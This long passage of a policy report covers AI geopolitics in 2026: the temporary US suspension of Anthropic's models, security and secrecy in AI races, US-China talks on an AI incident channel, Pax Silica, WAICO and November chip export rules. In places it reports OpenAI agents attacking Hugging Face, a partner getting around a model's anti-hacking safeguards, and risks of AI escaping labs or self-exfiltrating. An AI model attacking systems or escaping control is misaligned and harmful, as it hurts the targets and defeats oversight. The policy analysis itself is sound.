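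The government was worried about misuse rather than stolen weights. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner the government trusted, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking. Anthropic answered that the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

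Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched the model off while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were trying it out. The order was prompted by a weakness in the safeguards, and it shut out people who could have looked for more weaknesses.

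It also weakened allies' trust in the United States. A spokesman for the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological independence. European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Some wanted Europe to build its own models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought it could not compete and should secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. Britain had chosen to build its own bomb after the American cut-off of 1946.

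The government soon allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and access began to return the next day. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had made the models safe enough.

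Critics argued that the shutdown had given Chinese developers valuable time to catch up. No public data show how much they gained, and the 18-day suspension was short compared with a lead of six to nine months. The order did not make the weights more secure. It prevented Chinese companies from distilling the two models, but only by keeping every customer from using them.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, but warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

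### Whether strong security calms a race

A secure lead allows a developer to be cautious, but theft can make the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model less careful. A leader that expects theft has little reason to wait, because each month of delay gives thieves another month to succeed. Theft also adds competitors, and if criminals or several governments obtain the weights, the leader can no longer make the world safer just by slowing down.

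Thiergart and colleagues note that many of the barriers against theft would also help stop a misaligned AI from copying itself out of the laboratory, which makes strong security useful even without rivals.

The case against secrecy starts with the fact that a lead allows a company to be cautious but does not force it to be. A company that feels safe from theft may use its lead to get further ahead, and secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to see. Secrecy can also hide accidents. Outsiders know how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face partly because METR investigated and published its findings. If the same agents had been in an isolated laboratory, they might have harmed nobody, but outsiders might never have learned that they had tried.

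Secrecy also hides good behaviour. From outside, a closed laboratory that has paused looks the same as one that is racing, which makes mutual restraint hard to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether security could be harmful for this reason. A government that can neither steal a rival's work nor see its progress may fear the worst and attack. Deterrence by sabotage also requires projects that rivals can see into.

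These objections apply more to hiding a project's progress than to securing its weights. A company can keep its weights on an isolated network and still tell outsiders how much computing power it uses, when it begins training and what its safety tests have found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for stricter security for weights than for ideas, for instance the fourth level for weights and the second for ideas. Researchers could still discuss safety methods under that arrangement, and evaluators could report on the company's pace.

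The drawback is that some ideas will reach rivals, and six months of them may be worth 40% of a rival's computing bill. Someone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage may think this concedes too much. But the strictest rules for protecting ideas are also the most likely to slow research badly, and in the example above, a 25% slowdown reduces the lead as much as a successful theft does.

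## The United States and China: the talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China guard their AI from each other, but their governments have begun to discuss the dangers they share. Officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, and another in New York in September 2026, under President Trump. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets either inspect the other's work.

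### Geneva, Lima and a year without talks

Biden and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue at a summit in San Francisco, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement and planned no projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

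The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the technical ministries in support. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included AI safety specialists. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier used climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

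At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and Chinese scholars also describe it as a consensus between the two presidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva talks with producing this consensus.

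The Lima statement leaves both countries free to use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders. If a president ordered a launch because of an AI system's false alarm, a human would still have made the decision. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on more detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

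After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the governments never scheduled a second round of talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes the dialogue as effectively at a standstill. The two countries still negotiated about AI, but mostly about chips.

### The three summits of 2026

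Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials at first confirmed this only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the United States on the subject, said the talks would produce a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

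US and Chinese economic officials finally discussed sharing information and giving early warnings when they met in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. When the visit ended on 25 September, each government published its own list of results. Both lists, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words to announce a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

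The third summit took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. Nine days earlier, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese government has not published a statement that the two sides agreed to either measure.

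| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Regular dialogue | Agreed, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expected it | No specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen |
| Human control of military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI in general to stay under human control |
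| The name "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording but writes "AI" |

The military agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement if China confirmed it. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also described it inconsistently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. Taken literally, the first version would cover the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, while the second would let a machine start any operation that was not "major". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans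 in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

Even a clear rule would be hard to apply in a fast-moving battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Commanders under pressure to decide quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends, unless the rule lists the decisions that people must make themselves.

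The name matters mainly for prestige. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wrote after the September summit that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence" too. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "attaches importance" to the American position. This courtesy required no concession from China. But the name also makes the agreement less clear, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. An "SI incident" could therefore be anything from a faulty chatbot to an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

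A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. Officials have mentioned two pieces of unfinished business for the meeting, both about trade: tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's imports, and a truce that expires on 10 January.

### What each government wants and suspects

Bessent argues that the United States can discuss safety with China because it is ahead. He has also said the country will put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world. As Fudan University's researchers point out, his focus on terrorists and criminals suits both governments because it moves the conversation away from what the two states might do to each other.

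Trump is more doubtful. Asked about guardrails in May, he said he wanted some, but that they were hard to add while the two countries were competing. His view is in tension with Bessent's. If the American lead makes talks possible, the United States has a reason to protect that lead before anything else, and to stop talking if it shrinks. In November Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

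American officials also accuse China of taking AI technology that it cannot build itself. In a White House memo from the spring, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Anyone who believes this will hesitate to show Chinese officials how American companies test their models. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that engagement could limit risks and test China's commitments but would not end the competition.

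The main fear on the Chinese side is that safety rules would be used against China. Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of Fudan's CGAIG, supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods if both sides share equally. AI Safety China quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance rules written by the United States alone. She also worries that "AI security" could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

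The chip trade shows where this fear comes from. US rules from January 2026 require Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before they reach Chinese buyers, and give the US government a share of the revenue. Researchers at Fudan University report that this has heightened Chinese worries about tampering and "backdoors". If the Chinese government suspects that chip inspections are a cover for sabotage, it will probably suspect AI inspections too.

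Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators also questioned why Washington wanted to talk, saying that the Trump administration feared losing its lead and would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The administration did tighten them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

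Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had warned against this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), asking both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. She blames both for the distrust. The United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat. China calls for serious technical talks but has not said publicly what it wants from them, which leaves the United States to set most of the agenda. Chinese authorities have also added to the suspicion. After a national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

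China gains standing from the talks, whatever they achieve. When Bessent spoke of "the two AI superpowers", researchers at Fudan University took it as the first public American admission that China was a peer. In the same interview, however, he called the Chinese "substantially behind us". The United States, meanwhile, can present itself as the leader that decides when to talk. Both countries can gain this kind of prestige at once, unlike the prestige of building superintelligence first, and it gives each a reason to keep meeting.

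### How an incident channel could work

Some officials and journalists compare the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but such a channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither government has since published any rules.

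The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, has proposed a design. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four tasks:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of an incident
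- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, whose members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from the AI industry. The governments would set these up in phases. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a collision caused by a drone, would go through existing defence channels.

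**What to report.** Xiao lists major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious cyberattacks that use AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. The case for reporting is strongest when an AI attacks computers in the other country without orders. Researchers at the Center for International Security and Strategy warn that governments could easily mistake such an attack for a deliberate one. A useful warning would tell the other government which systems were at risk and how to recognise and block the AI's activity. It would not need to include the model's weights or training methods. Reporting weaknesses is riskier, because the country that receives the report could exploit them before the other country has fixed them.

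AI companies will usually learn of an incident before their governments do. Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" to describe how companies and universities have most of the knowledge, while only governments can manage an international crisis. A warning would have to pass from an American company to an American agency, then to a Chinese agency, then to the Chinese company or hospital under attack, and officials could delay it at every step. As a simple first step, Xiao suggests naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

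The July attack on Hugging Face shows why a strict reporting deadline would be difficult. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. It therefore could not have reported its role within a day of the attack. A better rule would start the clock when a company first suspects its own system. The company would then have to send a short warning within hours, even if much of it was guesswork, and a full report later.

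A government that reports an incident reveals an embarrassing failure and perhaps a secret ability. It may also invite punishment, since Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Chinese companies can ban American models. Suppose that reporting does the government harm R, that it suffers harm L if its rival discovers an incident it tried to hide, and that the chance of discovery is d. It does better to report whenever d × L is greater than R. For example, if a discovered cover-up does five times as much harm as reporting, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%.

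If an AI attacks foreign computers, the victims are very likely to notice. Staying silent is also dangerous, since the rival may think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. But if an AI nearly escapes from a closed laboratory and its developers stop it, foreigners will probably never hear of it. The channel would therefore work better for accidents that have already crossed a border than for the near misses that could teach both countries the most about loss of control.

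The governments could encourage such reports by promising not to impose sanctions over anything the other side reports promptly. They would also have to guard against false reports, since a state could launch a deliberate cyberattack and call it an accident. They should therefore trust a warning only if it includes enough technical detail to help the victim stop the attack. The joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose would let experts check the account afterwards.

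### The maritime precedent

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998 to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. They draw three conditions for success from such precedents: regular meetings, a narrow subject, and a practical or strategic benefit for both sides.

The agreement seems to meet those conditions now. Officers from the two countries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in November, during the week of the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how well ships and aircraft had followed the agreed rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

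The agreement's consultations between officers also failed to prevent a military accident in 2001 or to settle it quickly. That April, three years after the two countries signed the agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days while the governments argued about who was to blame.

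The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two militaries therefore went 20 months without one of their main forums for preventing accidents between them, starting at a time when an accident was unusually likely.

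An AI channel could also be cut off if either government treated it as a favour to withdraw in a quarrel. To guard against this, the governments could separate emergency warnings from the regular dialogue. Diplomats could then cancel a meeting in protest while technical staff kept answering the emergency line. The governments could also test the line every week, so that an unanswered test would serve as a warning.

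AI is a harder subject for talks than ships, for two reasons. Both navies know at once when their ships collide, but the victim of an AI attack may not know who or what is responsible. Navies also command their own ships, while most frontier AI belongs to private companies, and their governments may not hear about problems at those companies.

### What the talks leave out

The two governments have not announced any limits on the size, ability or number of AI systems, or any inspections of laboratories and data centres. They have not even publicly agreed to tell each other when a company starts training a more capable model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint lasts only if each competitor can quickly see whether the other is speeding up. An incident channel would not reveal this, because it covers only failures, and a country could speed up without having one to report.

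The exchange of testing practice that Bessent described could help each country understand the other's published results, if Chinese and American testers used the same methods. But he spoke only of tests before a model's release, which could miss models kept for internal use. If the two sides shared their methods but kept the results secret, the exchange would still help a careful developer find faults, but it would not show whether a rival had been careful.

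The talks therefore do more to prevent war by mistake than to prevent loss of control. If an AI escaped and attacked foreign power stations, a prompt warning could keep the victim's government from retaliating and might also help people contain the damage. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. But the channel would do nothing to stop a developer from building a superintelligence that nobody could contain.

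The channel does not require any American company to slow down, change a product or admit an inspector, so Trump could support it while attacking international rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

Xi supports the channel for nearly the opposite reason. In July he called for common international rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and China wants the United Nations to lead in making them. In Shenzhen he asked the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi can treat the talks as part of a wider system of rules, while Trump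 can treat them as a way to manage risks without one. The two leaders can postpone this disagreement while the talks stay narrow, but not if the talks turn to limits.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of the talks expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes badly wrong. Xiao hopes that emergency contacts will grow into a permanent system for crises. The record since 2024 partly supports them. The two presidents made the Lima statement six months after their officials first met in Geneva. If China confirms Bessent's claim about military decisions, the principle in that statement would extend from nuclear weapons to other forces.

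The Cold War is an encouraging but inconclusive example. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had earlier frightened both governments into wanting agreements, so the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty.

The maritime agreement is a less encouraging example, because it suggests that narrow talks can continue for decades without broadening. After 28 years, officers still meet to discuss safe distances and radio calls, and their meetings have not led to any limit on either navy. The agreement was not designed to produce such limits, so their absence is not a failure.

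Critics could even argue that such talks replace stronger measures. Bessent called the planned AI protocol one of the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit, months before any talks began. Leaders who can claim credit for merely planning talks have less reason to attempt anything difficult, and voters who hear that the two countries have an AI safety channel may assume that someone is controlling the technology.

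For now this danger seems small, because the talks have not displaced a stronger agreement. Trump would reject a limit on development with or without an incident channel, and China has not publicly proposed such a limit to him. The more likely problem is that the announced channel never starts working. If it does, it could save time if a serious accident later persuades both governments to accept a limit. They would already have shared definitions, technical contacts and some experience of each other's honesty, all of which they would need to monitor a limit. Establishing these from nothing might take negotiators as long as the entire American lead over China.

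Much of the present progress depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats in the Congress that meets in January plan to press for stricter chip controls. A written procedure with named officials on both sides would be more likely to last through the next dispute than a friendship between presidents. Their next opportunity to announce one is the meeting in Miami.

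## Blocs: an American-led coalition, a Chinese-led organization and the middle powers

The United States and China both depend on other countries for their AI. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Chinese developers rent such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Both governments have recently tried to gather other countries around their AI industries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition, and China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Most of the countries they are trying to attract are at best middle powers, states that have influence and resources but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI on their own.

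### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed a declaration on a secure supply chain for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India followed. The National (2026) reported that the coalition had 24 members by June 2026. Taiwan takes part but has not signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

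The non-binding founding declaration encourages members to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models, and to "reduce coercive dependencies" on countries such as China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as mainly a signal to the rest of the world, because it gathered existing agreements under one name and added no new chip policy. Some observers in India called the coalition a "club" whose members could control bottlenecks in the chip trade, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that the State Department always presented it as more about AI than chips.

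On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. They agreed to jointly protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give an enemy a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also plan five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

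The declaration does not promise any member a quota of chips, access to a particular model or a say in how American companies develop AI. It covers theft, misuse and disruption, but not loss of control.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

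Safety is one of the Chinese-led organization's stated purposes, but not one of Pax Silica's. However, Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no safety tests, inspections or limits on development, and no chips, money or models that members must share.

Countries that join WAICO gain status more clearly than they gain technology. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference where Xi spoke that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China gains prestige as the host, and small states gain a voice on a subject that a few companies and two governments otherwise dominate. Membership will matter less, though, if the organization never decides anything important.

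China has little technology that it can offer only to WAICO members. Nearly all its leading models are open-weight, so a Pakistani university can download one whether or not Pakistan belongs to WAICO. Advanced chips would be a stronger attraction, but Chinese developers are short of those themselves. WAICO also doesn't require its members to break with the United States, and Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. WAICO is therefore closer to a forum for making rules than to a bloc that pools resources and shuts others out.

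### Middle powers' own projects

The European Union has concentrated on pooling computers. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The same month, 20 European research institutes, companies and computing centres started OpenEuroLLM to build open models for Europe's languages. Its budget of €37.4 million was about half the reported cost of training GPT-4, which was already two years old. South Korea's government instead picked five domestic teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model, and helped them with chips and data.

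These projects can give a country models that work well in its own language and that no foreign government can switch off. They are too small to win a race to superintelligence, and the gigafactories would still need American-designed chips. A shared international laboratory would be a more ambitious way to pool resources, and a later section covers proposals for one.

Europe goes furthest on safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

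| | Pax Silica | WAICO | EU projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 countries in June 2026, including the United States, Japan, India and Britain | 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | The EU's 27 states, with their companies and institutes |
| What they share | Supply-chain plans, investment, protection of technology | A forum for rules and cooperation | Computing power, research money, open models |
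| What stays outside | Model weights and control over chip exports | Chinese chips and control over Chinese developers | The strongest private models |
| Safety | Theft, misuse and disruption | A stated aim, with no announced checks | Legal duties that cover loss of control |

### How the chip rule of November 2026 works

One day after the San Francisco Declaration, the United States, its leading signatory, restricted sales of advanced chips to Singapore, another signatory. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says the new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

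Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, has three main parts:

- **Data centres.** Exporters anywhere need a licence to supply a data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Existing data centres above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
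- **Destinations.** Advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The UAE also needs licences, except for dealings among companies that the US government has already approved.
- **Chip designers.** Chip factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government trusts the company that designed them.

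Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for data centres as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked sites. Exporters must also ask foreign data centre operators who their customers are and who owns those customers. If an operator won't answer, the US government presumes that the exporter knew about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

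A Malaysian company that wanted 2,000 H200s to serve local hospitals would need a licence because it is not American. If Amazon built an identical data centre next door, the exporter would only have to file a report. If the Malaysian company moved to Japan, its location would no longer require a licence, but it would still need one if it rented 800 of the chips to Alibaba.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls the rules a two-tier system that favours American cloud companies. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rules would hurt research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, while those that rent from an American company would notice less change. Middle powers can still use AI under these rules, but they will find it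 harder to stop depending on the United States.

### Why the United States restricted its own partners

The American government has evidence for its worry about Southeast Asia. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said that the four countries there had been major hubs for chips that were being sent to China or rented by Chinese AI companies. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk found Brazil's inclusion more surprising, though he noted that Brazil has laxer rules on disclosing who runs a company.

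Suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, made the restriction easier to pass. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspect it of diverting some of them to China. The company says its business is lawful.

Membership of Pax Silica gave countries little protection from the rule, which leaves three of the nine that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States worse off. Singapore and the UAE face licence requirements. Israel is not among the countries whose chip designers can qualify as "authorized", so an Israeli designer without separate US government approval may have trouble getting its chips made. Indonesia, a member of WAICO, is on the same list as Singapore, but Pakistan and Russia already faced stricter controls. The Commerce Department chose countries mostly based on the risk that chips would reach China, and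 it can add more later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Its home affairs ministry says that American investigators did little to help its inquiries into suspicious server sales, despite repeated requests. One might have expected a coalition that had already agreed to protect technology together to share evidence about those sales first, and to restrict a partner only if that failed.

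The United States can answer that consultation would have warned smugglers and given companies time to stockpile chips. It also could not safely trust every member, because the coalition's advantage shrinks if even one rents out enough chips to train a frontier Chinese model.

BIS released the rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst quoted by CNA, thought it might give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip". The Treasury, which wrote the rule with the National Security Council, also speaks for the United States in the AI talks with China. Neither government has announced a deal over the rule. But if Trump offered to relax it in return for a Chinese concession, Singapore's access to chips would depend on a negotiation it had no part in.

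### What holds a bloc together

Chips are the strongest tie in the American coalition, because no other country can supply as many of the same quality. Investment and trade also tie the members together, since the Gulf states have capital and energy to invest in data centres and American companies want customers abroad. Japan, South Korea and Australia also get military protection through defence treaties with the United States, and have no comparable guarantee from anyone else.

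Each of these ties can also cause resentment. A supplier that can withhold chips has power over its allies as well as its rivals, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models had already shown with software. Even before anyone refuses a licence, uncertainty can hold up construction. Hendrichs expects new projects to be delayed by months, because lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

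China is also too good a customer for many members to give up. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote the analyst Greg Poling's summary of the American message to companies that want advanced chips: "you can't have Chinese customers, period." China may punish companies that comply. In 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies that carried out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking Chinese law. A company running a data centre in Singapore might then be unable to obey both countries' rules.

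Malaysia probably has the most to lose because it gained the most from Southeast Asia's data centre boom, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, according to the same article. Governments that lost this business to American companies may doubt that the rule is purely about security.

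If the United States refuses licences too often, it may push countries towards Chinese chips and help WAICO become a rival bloc, which it is not yet. If it grants nearly all of them, it will keep its partners but leave many of the routes to China open.

### What a race would mean for middle powers

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a December 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, examines what would happen to all these countries in an uncontrolled race. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence.

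The paper assumes that countries reach no agreement to stop dangerous AI development, and that access to the best AI matters more than any other source of power. As in the dominance doctrine, the leader's advantage keeps growing. The United States and China therefore back their projects with the full resources of the state. The race ends in war, loss of control or one country's permanent dominance over all others. War is most likely if progress is predictable or easy for rivals to observe, because the country that is behind can then tell it is losing.

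Middle powers do badly in all three. They have little chance of winning, and none can single-handedly force a superpower to stop. The obvious alternative is to join one superpower and hope it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager".

The ally's bet on its patron succeeds only if several things go right. Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60% chance of being ahead at the end, and then an 80% chance each of avoiding a major war, keeping control of its AI and respecting its ally's independence. The probability that the ally survives with its independence intact is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%. The last condition is easy to overlook. A patron with a decisive advantage would no longer need its ally's ports, money or chip machines, and the ally could do nothing if the patron broke its promises.

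This conclusion depends on the dominance doctrine. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with superior AI, a nuclear-armed middle power such as Britain or France could keep its independence under any winner. If AI mainly brings wealth, joining the country with the best models is a sensible way to get them early. The paper says its forecast is less certain if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, but it expects trouble for middle powers even then, because foreign AI could take over their citizens' jobs while the profits go to American and Chinese companies.

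### What role-playing games add

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise that lets players strike bargains that formal models might leave out. Players act as governments and AI companies, usually American and Chinese. They decide what to research and which policies to adopt, negotiate in public or in secret, and respond to crises as AI becomes more capable. Facilitators judge the results.

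*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and good endings usually required cooperation between players who had reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a theft could change who was ahead.

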